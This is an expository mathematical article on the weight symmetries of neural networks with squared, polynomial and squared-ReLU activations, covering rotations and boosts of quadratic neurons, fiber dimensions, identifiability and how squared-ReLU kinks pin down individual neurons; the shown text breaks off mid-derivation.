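# Weight symmetries of networks with quadratic, polynomial and squared-ReLU activations

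## Background: when different weights compute the same function

A weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Every ordinary network has some, because reordering its hidden neurons doesn't change the output. The number of additional symmetries depends on the activation, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted input. When the activation is a square or a higher power, that number also depends on how many outputs the network has, and much of the mathematics is that of quadratic forms.

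### Weights, functions and fibers

The simplest case has one hidden layer. An input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, goes to $n$ hidden neurons. Neuron $i$ forms the weighted sum $w_i^\top x$, applies the activation $\sigma$ to it, and adds the result to the output with a weight $a_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x).$$

The vector $w_i$ is the neuron's read-in vector, and the number $a_i$ is its readout weight. If the network has several outputs, each neuron has one readout weight per output, and these form a readout column $p_i$. If $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the read-in vectors and $P$ is the matrix whose columns are the readout columns, the network is $f(x) = P\,\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, inside the activation. Appending a 1 to every input turns the bias into one more read-in weight, so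 the same formula applies.

For fixed layer sizes and a fixed activation, each choice of weights determines a function, but different weights often give the same function. The fiber of a function $f$ is the set of all weight settings that compute $f$. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a list of symmetries complete if they connect any two settings in the same fiber. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) relates fibers to how much a polynomial network can express. The dimension of the set of functions the network can compute equals the number of weights minus the dimension of a typical fiber, so each independent direction within that fiber lowers the dimension of the set by one.

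Interpreting a neuron from its weights means treating its read-in vector as evidence of what the network computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) find this assumption behind many methods for interpreting networks and brains. If another weight setting in the same fiber has no neuron with that read-in vector, the vector is evidence about the setting that training happened to reach, and the function alone does not determine it.

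Two changes of weights do little harm to such a reading. One is to reorder the neurons, each together with its readout. The other is to rescale a read-in vector and compensate in the readout, which works whenever the activation turns a factor on its input into a factor on its output. For the power $z^k$,

$$a\,(w^\top x)^k = \frac{a}{c^k}\,(c\,w^\top x)^k \qquad (c \neq 0),$$

so that $3(x_1+2x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac34(2x_1+4x_2)^2$ are the same neuron in two sizes. The direction of the read-in vector survives, up to sign. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, trace the two changes to different origins: reordering comes from the wiring of the network and is available for any activation, whereas rescaling comes from the activation. ReLU, the activation that returns $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, allows only positive factors $c$. The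 sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, allows none except 1. Reordering and rescaling together are the trivial symmetries, and the open matter is whether a given network has any others.

### The intertwiner group

A systematic way to look for them comes from Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Take an invertible $n \times n$ matrix $A$ and replace $W$ by $AW$, so that each neuron now receives a mixture of what the neurons received before. Sometimes an invertible matrix $B$ applied after the activation has exactly the same effect:

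$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \qquad \text{for every } z \in \mathbb{R}^n.$$

The matrices $A$ for which such a $B$ exists are closed under products and inverses, so they form a group, called the intertwiner group of the activation.

Each member gives a weight symmetry. Let $W_1$ feed the activation and $W_2$ read it out. Change the first to $AW_1$ and the second to $W_2B^{-1}$. Then

$$W_2B^{-1}\,\sigma(AW_1x) = W_2B^{-1}B\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

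Applying $A$ before the activation is equivalent to applying $B$ after it, and the next layer's weights cancel $B$. In a deeper network, each hidden layer $i$ can have its own pair $A_i, B_i$. The weights $W_i$ become $A_iW_iB_{i-1}^{-1}$ and the biases $b_i$ become $A_ib_i$, so the factor $B_{i-1}^{-1}$ cancels the $B_{i-1}$ from the previous layer.

The matrix $A$ determines $B$. Let $z$ be the $j$-th standard basis vector $e_j$, which has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If $\sigma(0)=0$ and $\sigma(1)=1$, then $\sigma(e_j)=e_j$, so column $j$ of $B$ must be column $j$ of $A$ with the activation applied to each entry. The identity, ReLU and all powers satisfy both conditions. Godfrey and colleagues calculated the following groups for these activations.

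| Activation | Members $A$ of the intertwiner group | Matching $B$ | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ (identity) | all invertible matrices | $A$ | $n^2$ |
| ReLU | a permutation times a diagonal matrix with positive entries | $A$ | $n$ |
| $z^k$, $k \ge 2$ | a permutation times a diagonal matrix with non-zero entries | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $k$ | $n$ |

If the activation is the identity, the network computes the matrix product $W_2W_1$, which doesn't change when any invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the two factors. The choice of this matrix has $n^2$ continuous parameters. A nonlinear activation reduces them to $n$, one scale for each neuron.

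For the square the proof takes a few lines. Write $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ for one row of $A$ and $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$ for the same row of $B$. The intertwiner condition for this row is

$$(\alpha_1z_1+\dots+\alpha_nz_n)^2 = \beta_1z_1^2+\dots+\beta_nz_n^2 \qquad \text{for every } z.$$

For any two different indices $j$ and $k$, we can set all coordinates except $z_j$ and $z_k$ to zero. At $z_j=z_k=1$ the equation becomes $(\alpha_j+\alpha_k)^2=\beta_j+\beta_k$, and at $z_j=1$, $z_k=-1$ it becomes $(\alpha_j-\alpha_k)^2=\beta_j+\beta_k$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $4\alpha_j\alpha_k=0$, so at most one entry in the row is non-zero. Since $A$ is invertible, every row has exactly one non-zero entry, and these entries are in different columns. So $A$ is a permutation times a diagonal matrix, which can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

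Godfrey and colleagues prove the same form for any activation whose derivative is not constant and exists everywhere except at finitely many points. They differentiate the condition with respect to $z_j$, which gives $\sigma'\big(\sum_k \alpha_k z_k\big)\,\alpha_j=\beta_j\,\sigma'(z_j)$. The right side depends only on $z_j$, so the left side cannot change when the other coordinates vary. If $\alpha_j$ is non-zero, this requires all the other $\alpha_k$ to be zero.

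### What the intertwiner condition leaves out

A network of squared neurons can have nontrivial symmetries that the intertwiner condition misses, because the condition requires more than an unchanged function. The matrix $B$ is invertible, so the new activations determine each of the old ones, but the function depends only on $P\,\sigma(Wx)$, the combinations of activations that the output layer computes. With a single output, this is one number for each input, however many neurons there are. The condition must also hold for every $z$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$, including vectors that $Wx$ never reaches when the network has more neurons than inputs. Godfrey and colleagues accordingly call the symmetries in their groups "built-in". The full symmetry group can be larger, and a little algebra shows that it is for the square.

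A quadratic form is a function in which every term has degree two, such as

$$q(x) = x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2 .$$

One can write it as $x^\top S x$ with a symmetric matrix $S$, one that equals its own mirror image across the diagonal:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every quadratic form in $d$ variables can be written as $x^\top Mx$ for exactly one symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $M$. The diagonal of $M$ holds the coefficients of the squares $x_j^2$, and the coefficient of each mixed term $x_jx_k$ is split evenly between entries $(j,k)$ and $(k,j)$. An uneven split gives the same form, but the matrix is no longer symmetric. A network of squared neurons with one output computes a quadratic form, since $a_i(w_i^\top x)^2 = x^\top(a_iw_iw_i^\top)x$, and its symmetric matrix is $M = \sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top$.

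An eigenvector of $S$ is a non-zero vector $v$ that $S$ merely stretches: $Sv=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Here $S$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$, so these two vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $3$ and $-1$. They are perpendicular. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and along them the form loses its mixed terms:

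$$q(x)=3\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2=\tfrac32(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is a network with two squared neurons. Its read-in vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its readout weights $\tfrac32$ and $-\tfrac12$. But completing the square, as in school algebra, gives another:

$$q(x)=(x_1+2x_2)^2-3x_2^2 ,$$

with read-in vectors $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$ and readout weights $1$ and $-3$. No read-in vector of the second network is a multiple of one in the first, so no combination of reordering and rescaling leads from one to the other. They lie in the same fiber all the same.

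The matrix that carries the first pair of read-in vectors to the second is

$$A=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has no zero entry, so it is not in the intertwiner group of the square. The second network contains the activation $x_2^2$, which is not a linear combination of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, because $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have equal coefficients in every such combination. So no matrix $B$ maps the first network's activations to the second's, even though the two networks' weighted sums are equal.

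The two networks do share a pattern of signs, with one positive and one negative readout weight. The signature of a quadratic form is the number of positive and the number of negative eigenvalues of $S$, here one of each. By Sylvester's law of inertia, every way of writing the form as a weighted sum of squares of linearly independent readings has the same numbers of positive and negative weights. We can check this by hand in the example. Two positive weights would make $q$ positive at every non-zero input, but $q(1,-1)=-2$. The weights can't both be negative either, since $q(1,1)=6$.

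The example also shows that an existing catalog of symmetries is incomplete for the square with one output. Theiss and colleagues study even activations, those with $\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$, which include the square. They prove that if the symmetries in their catalog cannot make a network any smaller, then every neuron's response pattern persists, up to a scale factor, in every network those symmetries can reach. The response $(x_1+x_2)^2$ has no counterpart in the second network above, so those symmetries cannot reach that network from the first. This is consistent with their result, because they explicitly do not claim that their symmetries exhaust the fiber.

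### Generic weights and identifiable architectures

Some coincidences in the weights enlarge the fiber of almost any network. If two neurons have the same read-in vector, only the sum of their readouts matters, so one can shift readout weight between them freely. If a neuron has readout zero, its read-in vector can be anything. Theorems about symmetries exclude such cases with the word "generic". A property is generic if it holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero, which random weights drawn from a continuous distribution hit with probability zero. Trained weights are not random draws, so a generic property is not guaranteed to hold for a trained network.

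Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, define two senses in which a network's function determines its weights. An architecture is globally identifiable if, for generic weights, all other settings in the same fiber differ only by trivial symmetries. It is finitely identifiable if, for generic weights, only finitely many alternatives remain apart from those symmetries. Rescaling has to count as trivial for pure powers because it alone makes the generic fiber infinite, as *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) notes. Otherwise, no such network would be identifiable in either sense. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, count only reordering as trivial, because they study activations that mix several powers, and a factor $c$ on the input multiplies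 each power by a different amount.

A count of dimensions shows that two squared neurons with two inputs and one output fail both standards for generic weights. The network has six weights: four in the read-in vectors and two in the readout. A quadratic form in two variables has three coefficients, and the eigenvector construction produces every such form with two neurons. The generic fiber therefore has dimension $6-3=3$. Rescaling the two neurons accounts for two of these dimensions and reordering for none. Because one dimension remains, the two networks computed above belong to a continuous family of weight settings with the same function. The transformations that generate this family are rotations or close relatives of rotations. This agrees with the sufficient condition for global identifiability in Usevich and colleagues, which requires an activation of degree three or more for a single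 output.

Marchetti and colleagues describe nonlinear activations as reducing the full matrix symmetry of a linear network to reordering and possibly rescaling. They cite proofs of this for polynomial activations of high degree, but degree two is not high enough when the network has only one output.

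## Squared neurons with one output: a continuous group of rotations

A network of $r$ squared neurons with one output computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}a_i(w_i^\top x)^2=x^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(a)\,W\,x ,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(a)$ is the diagonal matrix of the readout weights. Since a quadratic form has only one symmetric matrix, here $S=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(a)\,W$, two weight settings lie in the same fiber exactly when they give the same $S$. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, accordingly describe the quadratic network by $S$ instead of its weights. To find the fiber, we need to know in how many ways a given $S$ factors.

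### Rotating neurons with equal readouts

Suppose first that all readout weights are 1, so that $S=W^\top W$. Let $R$ belong to the orthogonal group $O(r)$, the rotations and reflections of $r$-dimensional space. These are the matrices with $R^\top R=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Replacing $W$ by $RW$ leaves $S$ as it was:

$$(RW)^\top(RW)=W^\top R^\top R\,W=W^\top W .$$

In geometric terms, $f(x)$ is the squared length of the vector $Wx$, and rotations preserve length. The individual activations change, but their sum doesn't.

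Take two neurons with read-in vectors $(\sqrt3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The network computes $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, and its neurons look easy to interpret, since one reads only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. Now rotate by 45 degrees:

$$RW=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt3&-1\\\sqrt3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new read-in vectors are about $(1.22,-0.71)$ and $(1.22,0.71)$, each of squared length $(3+1)/2=2$. Both neurons now look like mixtures of the two inputs. The function is still the same, because the mixed terms cancel:

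$$\tfrac12(\sqrt3x_1-x_2)^2+\tfrac12(\sqrt3x_1+x_2)^2=3x_1^2+x_2^2 .$$

Other angles work as well. The table also lists each neuron's strength, which is its readout weight times the squared length of its read-in vector. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its strength, but rotation does.

| Rotation | First read-in vector | Second read-in vector | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | $(\sqrt3,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 3 and 1 |
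| 30° | $(\tfrac32,\,-\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| 45° | $(\sqrt{3/2},\,-\sqrt{1/2})$ | $(\sqrt{3/2},\,\sqrt{1/2})$ | 2 and 2 |
| 90° | $(0,\,-1)$ | $(\sqrt3,\,0)$ | 1 and 3 |

The 90-degree rotation only swaps the neurons and flips a sign, so it is a trivial symmetry. The 30- and 45-degree rotations are nontrivial because they change the angle between the read-in vectors, which falls from 90 degrees in the first row to 60 in the third. The strengths still add up to 4 in every row, because their sum is the trace of $S$ (the sum of its diagonal entries).

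At angle $t$ the first read-in vector is $(\sqrt3\cos t,-\sin t)$. As $t$ makes a full turn, this vector traces an ellipse and points in every direction of the plane. So for any direction, some network in the fiber has a neuron whose read-in vector points that way. The same is true of larger networks with positive readouts and linearly independent read-in vectors. The first row of $R$ can be any unit vector $u$, which makes the first neuron's new read-in vector $W^\top u$, and this can point anywhere in the span of the old ones. The function therefore determines the span of the read-in vectors, but not which directions within it belong to neurons.

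### Mixed signs and boosts

Unequal positive readouts add nothing new, since rescaling turns $a_i(w_i^\top x)^2$ into $(\sqrt{a_i}\,w_i^\top x)^2$. A negative readout can only become $-1$. Suppose, then, that the first $p$ neurons have readout $+1$ and the remaining $q$ have readout $-1$, and write $D$ for the diagonal matrix of these signs. Replacing $W$ by $RW$ preserves $S=W^\top DW$ whenever

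$$R^\top D R=D .$$

The matrices with this property form the indefinite orthogonal group $O(p,q)$. The group contains rotations among the positive neurons, rotations among the negative neurons, and boosts, which mix a positive neuron with a negative one. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, point out that quadratic networks always have these symmetries in addition to the trivial ones.

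The function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ gives a simple example. Its read-in vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with readouts $1$ and $-1$. Apply the boost

$$R=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new read-in vectors are $(\tfrac54,\tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac54)$, and

$$\frac{(5x_1+3x_2)^2}{16}-\frac{(3x_1+5x_2)^2}{16}=\frac{(25-9)\,x_1^2+(9-25)\,x_2^2}{16}=x_1^2-x_2^2 .$$

The strengths have changed from $1$ and $-1$ to $2.125$ and $-2.125$. Their sum is still zero, but their sizes have more than doubled. Rotating two positive neurons of strength 1 could not increase their strengths this much.

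Nothing stops us from applying the boost again. After ten rounds the read-in vectors are about $(512.0005,\,511.9995)$ and $(511.9995,\,512.0005)$. On the input $(1,0)$ the two activations are about $262{,}144.5$ and $262{,}143.5$, and the output is their difference, 1. A fiber with mixed signs thus contains networks with arbitrarily large weights, whose neurons nearly cancel. (On a computer, rounding errors would eventually spoil the cancellation.)

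Unlike rotations, boosts cannot turn a neuron's read-in vector to every direction. In this example the positive neuron's read-in vector has the form $\pm(\cosh\theta,\sinh\theta)$, where $\cosh$ and $\sinh$ are the hyperbolic cosine and sine. The first coordinate is larger in absolute value than the second, so the vector stays within 45 degrees of the $x_1$-axis. The negative neuron's read-in vector stays within 45 degrees of the $x_2$-axis.

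The two networks found earlier for $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$ also differ by a boost. Once we rescale their readouts to $\pm1$, the matrix that takes the first to the second is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{3/2}&-\sqrt{1/2}\\\sqrt{1/2}&-\sqrt{3/2}\end{pmatrix},$$

a boost combined with a sign flip of the negative neuron.

In *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding*, Rubin-Delanchy, Priebe and colleagues (2017) study the same group in a random graph model. Each node has a hidden vector, and two nodes with vectors $y$ and $z$ connect with probability $y^\top Dz$. Applying one matrix from $O(p,q)$ to all the vectors leaves these probabilities unchanged. If all signs are positive, this also preserves the distances between the vectors, so the ambiguity is often harmless. With mixed signs, the ambiguity matters because the distances can change. For example, they apply two members of the group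 to three equidistant points. One makes the blue point closer to the green point than to the red, and the other does the reverse. They therefore advise against clustering such vectors by distance.

The same warning applies to the hidden vectors $Wx$ of a quadratic network. In the example above, the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ start with hidden vectors of equal length, but the boost doubles the length of the first and halves that of the second. Comparing inputs by the distance between their hidden vectors therefore gives the same result after a rotation, but the result can change after a boost.

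*Hypothesis Testing for Equality of Latent Positions in Random Graphs* (2021) notes that, within this unbounded family, the factor built from the eigenvectors of $S$ has the smallest norm. For $x_1^2-x_2^2$, this factor gives the original network, whose squared read-in weights sum to 2, compared with 4.25 after one boost. When all readouts are fixed at 1, the norm does not single out a network, because every rotated network has the same sum. Which member training reaches depends on the starting weights.

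### Why nothing else preserves the function at full rank

Suppose $S$ has rank $r$, so that the network has no more neurons than the function needs. This requires $r\le d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and generic weights then satisfy the rank condition. At full rank, $O(p,q)$, rescaling and reordering together give the whole fiber. The proof uses only linear algebra. Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks*, proves this for readouts that all equal 1, and Arjevani and colleagues treat readouts of both signs.

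Take two weight settings with the same $S$. In both, every readout is non-zero and the read-in vectors are linearly independent, since otherwise $S$ would have lower rank. Rescale all readouts to $\pm1$. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the two networks have equally many positive readouts, so we can reorder the neurons until both networks have the same sign matrix $D$. Call their read-in matrices $W$ and $W'$. Then

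$$W^\top DW=W'^\top DW'=S .$$

Every row of $S$ is a combination of rows of $W$. Both sets of rows span $r$ dimensions, so they span the same space. The rows of $W'$ span it too, for the same reason. Hence each row of $W'$ is a combination of rows of $W$, which means that $W'=RW$ for some invertible matrix $R$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$W^\top\,(R^\top DR-D)\,W=0 .$$

Because the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, there is a matrix $V$ with $WV=I$. Multiplying $W^\top R^\top DRW=W^\top DW$ by $V^\top$ on the left and $V$ on the right gives $R^\top DR=D$, so $R$ belongs to $O(p,q)$. This $R$ is unique, since $RW=R'W$ implies $R=R'$.

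### Counting the free directions

The condition $R^\top DR=D$ equates two symmetric matrices, so it imposes $r(r+1)/2$ equations on the $r^2$ entries of $R$. That leaves

$$r^2-\frac{r(r+1)}2=\frac{r(r-1)}2$$

free dimensions, whatever the signs in $D$. This is one dimension for each pair of neurons: two neurons of equal sign can rotate into each other, and two of opposite sign can undergo a boost. A single neuron has no partner, and its read-in vector can only change sign. If the readouts are free as well, each neuron adds one scale, and the fiber has dimension

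$$\frac{r(r-1)}2+r=\frac{r(r+1)}2 .$$

For two neurons this is 3, in agreement with the earlier count for two inputs.

We can also check the general formula by subtracting dimensions. Cheng shows that the $d\times d$ symmetric matrices of rank $r$ with no negative eigenvalues form a space of dimension $dr-r(r-1)/2$. The dimension is the same for any fixed combination of eigenvalue signs. Subtracting it from the network's $r(d+1)$ weights gives $r(r+1)/2$ again. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, exactly half of the 10,100 dimensions of weight space, or 5,050, lie along the fiber.

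The count shows a limit of theories that remove only the trivial symmetries. Dong and Cheng's general framework treats weights as equivalent if they differ only by reordering neurons and positive rescaling. It applies where these symmetries account for every infinitesimal weight change that preserves the function. With two or more squared neurons and one output, no weight setting meets this condition, because each pair of neurons adds another direction in which the weights can change without changing the function. Their description of the quadratic case by $S$ avoids the problem, since treating weights with the same $S$ as equivalent also accounts for the rotations and boosts.

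### What data can reveal about the neurons

More data about the function cannot determine the neurons if the function itself doesn't. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study this in a teacher–student setting in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" with the same architecture infers the weights by Bayes' rule. The number of examples grows in proportion to $d^2$, as does the number of weights.

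For activations such as ReLU or tanh, their theory predicts a transition in networks with one hidden layer. Below a critical amount of data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher without separating its neurons. Above that amount, student neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons, those with the largest readouts first. A purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights never makes this transition. The teacher's outputs depend only on $W^\top W$, and a Gaussian distribution gives $W$ and $RW$ the same density for any rotation $R$, so neither the data nor the student's prior can distinguish them. An earlier analysis, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), likewise finds that with Gaussian weights the student's neurons align with the teacher's only if the activation has components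 above degree two.

The Gaussian assumption matters here because someone who knew, from a source other than the function, that every weight was $+1$ or $-1$ could rule out most rotations. Rotating a matrix of such entries usually produces other numbers.

### The connected pieces of the fiber

Two settings lie in the same connected piece of the fiber if a continuous path of weights joins them and the function stays the same all along it. Arjevani and colleagues count these pieces for a matrix $S$ with $s_+$ positive and $s_-$ negative eigenvalues:

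| Rank of $S$ | Signs of the non-zero eigenvalues | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| greater than $r$ | any | none, since the fiber is empty |
| equal to $r$ | all the same | $2$ |
| equal to $r$ | both signs | $4\binom{r}{s_+}$ |
| less than $r$ | any | $1$ |

The second row has two pieces because the determinant of $R$ is $1$ for rotations and $-1$ for reflections, so $R$ cannot change continuously from one to the other. For $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, one piece contains all the rotated networks in the earlier table, and the other contains the networks we get by also flipping the sign of one read-in vector.

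A readout can't change sign without passing through zero, which would lower the rank of $S$. When both signs are present, each of the $\binom{r}{s_+}$ choices of which neurons are positive therefore has its own pieces. Each choice has four, because $O(p,q)$ has four pieces, distinguished by the signs of the determinants of two blocks of $R$, one acting within the positive neurons and one acting within the negative neurons. Two neurons computing $x_1^2-x_2^2$ have $4\cdot2=8$ pieces, and ten neurons, five of each sign, have $4\cdot252=1{,}008$.

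The pieces of a full-rank fiber are all copies of one another, because flipping the signs of read-in vectors and reordering neurons leads from any piece to any other. Once we set these trivial symmetries aside, the fiber has just one piece. Arjevani and colleagues suggest the number of pieces as a local measure of how complex the training landscape is, but at full rank this number only counts symmetric copies.

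### How spare neurons join the pieces

If the network has more neurons than the rank of $S$, these barriers disappear. The smallest example is the function $x^2$ of a single input. With one neuron of readout 1, the read-in weight is $1$ or $-1$, and no continuous path of solutions joins them. With two such neurons, the condition is $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$, which describes a circle, so the path $(\cos t,\sin t)$ joins $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$. Halfway along, the first neuron's read-in weight is zero and the second neuron computes the whole function. The first neuron's weight then becomes negative.

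While a neuron's read-in vector is zero, its readout can take any value, including one of the opposite sign, without affecting the output. A spare neuron therefore also allows positive and negative neurons to swap places.

The general proof first moves any setting to one with as few active neurons as possible. If all $r$ neurons are active but $S$ has rank below $r$, the read-in vectors are linearly dependent, and a rotation or a boost can usually bring one of them to zero. This fails in some cases, such as when a positive and a negative neuron have the same read-in vector. The two neurons cancel, and no boost brings either vector to zero, but a boost can shrink both together. A spare neuron then allows the sign flips and exchanges that join the remaining settings.

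One step of the published proof wrongly assumes that the positive neurons' read-in vectors span the same space in any two minimal settings with the same readouts. The boost of $x_1^2-x_2^2$ is a counterexample. The theorem still holds because the full-rank argument provides a matrix in $O(p,q)$ that relates the active neurons of the two settings, and sign flips through the spare neuron reach every connected component of that group.

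When there are spare neurons, $O(p,q)$, rescaling and reordering no longer give the whole fiber, as canceling pairs also show. The read-in vector of such a pair can be any vector, including one along a direction on which the function doesn't depend, and an invertible matrix cannot turn non-zero read-in vectors into zeros. A network with more neurons than inputs always has spare neurons, because $S$ has rank at most $d$. The fiber through generic weights then has dimension $r(d+1)-d(d+1)/2$. With 100 inputs and 400 neurons, that is 35,350 of 40,400 dimensions.

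### Biases

Adding biases changes nothing essential, because the bias $b_i$ of neuron $i$ acts as a read-in weight on a constant input of 1:

$$\tilde x=(x,1),\qquad \tilde w_i=(w_i,b_i),\qquad f(x)=\sum_i a_i(\tilde w_i^\top\tilde x)^2=\tilde x^\top\tilde S\,\tilde x .$$

The matrix $\tilde S$ has size $d+1$ and holds the coefficients of the quadratic, linear and constant terms. The function determines $\tilde S$ even though the last input is always 1. Multiplying each term by the right power of an extra variable turns any polynomial of degree two into a quadratic form, and setting that variable to 1 recovers the polynomial. Usevich and colleagues call this one-to-one correspondence homogenization.

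So the same groups act, and they mix the biases along with the other weights. Give the second neuron of the first example a bias of 1, so that the network computes $3x_1^2+(x_2+1)^2$. The 45-degree rotation produces

$$\tfrac12(\sqrt3x_1-x_2-1)^2+\tfrac12(\sqrt3x_1+x_2+1)^2 ,$$

which is the same function. The biases have changed from $0$ and $1$ to $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so a neuron's bias is no better determined than its read-in vector. The proof and the dimension count carry over with $\tilde W$ in place of $W$, and full rank now allows up to $d+1$ neurons.

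Usevich and colleagues treat an output bias as the readout of an extra neuron that reads only the constant input. That neuron's read-in vector is fixed, so theorems about generic weights do not automatically apply to the extended network. With one squared layer, $r\le d$ and generic weights, however, the function determines the output bias. If the bias changed, the squared neurons would have to supply a compensating constant. This would raise the rank of their matrix from $r$ to $r+1$, which $r$ neurons cannot produce. Adding an output bias therefore leaves the rotations and boosts of the squared neurons unchanged.

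## Squared ReLU: rescaling remains, rotation goes

Squared neurons can rotate because each computes one quadratic form at every input, and only the sum of these forms matters. Squared ReLU keeps the square on one side of the plane $w^\top x=0$ and returns zero on the other:

$$\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^2 .$$

For generic weights, this change removes every rotation and boost. Each neuron keeps one continuous freedom, its scale. If $c$ is positive, then $\sigma(cz)=c^2\sigma(z)$, and therefore

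$$\frac{a}{c^2}\,\sigma(c\,w^\top x)=a\,\sigma(w^\top x).$$

Multiplying a squared-ReLU neuron's input weights $w$ by $c > 0$ leaves the network's function unchanged if the neuron's output weight $a$ is divided by $c^2$. A negative $c$ doesn't work, because it makes the neuron active on inputs where it used to return zero.

| Activation | Allowed factors $c$ | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | positive | $a/c$ |
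| square | any except zero | $a/c^2$ |
| squared ReLU | positive | $a/c^2$ |

This rescaling leaves the strength $a|w|^2$ unchanged, as it does for the plain square. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) describe the same property in terms of activations. They note that multiplying a squared-ReLU neuron's input by a positive number doesn't change where the neuron is active, but multiplies its output by the square of that number.

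The theorem of Godfrey and colleagues also applies to squared ReLU, so the intertwiner group contains only permutations and positive rescalings. But the plain square has a similarly small group and its neurons can still be rotated, so ruling out rotations for squared ReLU requires an argument about the function itself.

### The kink exposes each neuron

The gradient of a single neuron $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ is $2a\max(0,w^\top x)\,w$, which falls smoothly to zero at the plane $w^\top x=0$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, doesn't. It equals $2a\,ww^\top$ where the neuron is active and zero where it is inactive, so it jumps by

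$$2a\,ww^\top$$

as $x$ crosses the plane towards the active side.

For a whole network with one output and at least two inputs, we assume that no readout is zero and that no two read-in vectors lie on the same line, which is true of generic weights. The plane of neuron 1 then contains points that lie on no other neuron's plane. Near such a point, every other neuron computes either zero or one fixed quadratic form, so its Hessian is constant. The entire jump in the Hessian of $f$ therefore comes from neuron 1.

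The function alone therefore determines the planes, which are where the jumps occur. Each jump is a multiple of $ww^\top$, which gives the line on which $w$ lies, and its trace is $2a|w|^2$, twice the strength. Nothing more can be recovered, because rescaling $w$ can be offset by changing $a$.

Rotation would move the planes where the Hessian jumps. Take the two neurons with read-in vectors $(\sqrt3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and readouts 1, which could be rotated into each other without changing the output if the activation were quadratic. With squared ReLU, the Hessian jumps on the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$. After a 45-degree rotation, it would jump on the lines $\sqrt3x_1=x_2$ and $\sqrt3x_1=-x_2$. At the input $(0,1)$, the original network outputs 1, while the rotated one outputs 0.5 because one of its two neurons is inactive there.

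Any other network that computes the same function needs at least one neuron on each of these planes. If it has the same number of neurons, it has exactly one per plane. Its neurons then match the original ones up to reordering, positive rescaling and one remaining choice of sign.

The same approach works for ReLU, using jumps in the first derivative instead of the second, because squared ReLU and its first derivative are both continuous. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, point out that the gradient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer changes when the input crosses a neuron's plane, and that the neuron's magnitude can be determined from the size of that change. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses the piecewise linear geometry of ReLU networks to recover the weights of deep networks, up to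 permutation and positive rescaling.

### Which side of the plane is active

The jump doesn't show on which side of the plane the neuron is active. A neuron with read-in vector $-w$ and readout $-a$ has Hessian $-2a\,ww^\top$ before the crossing and zero after it. The change is again $2a\,ww^\top$. The two neurons differ by a smooth function:

$$a\,\sigma(w^\top x)-(-a)\,\sigma(-w^\top x)=a\,(w^\top x)^2 ,$$

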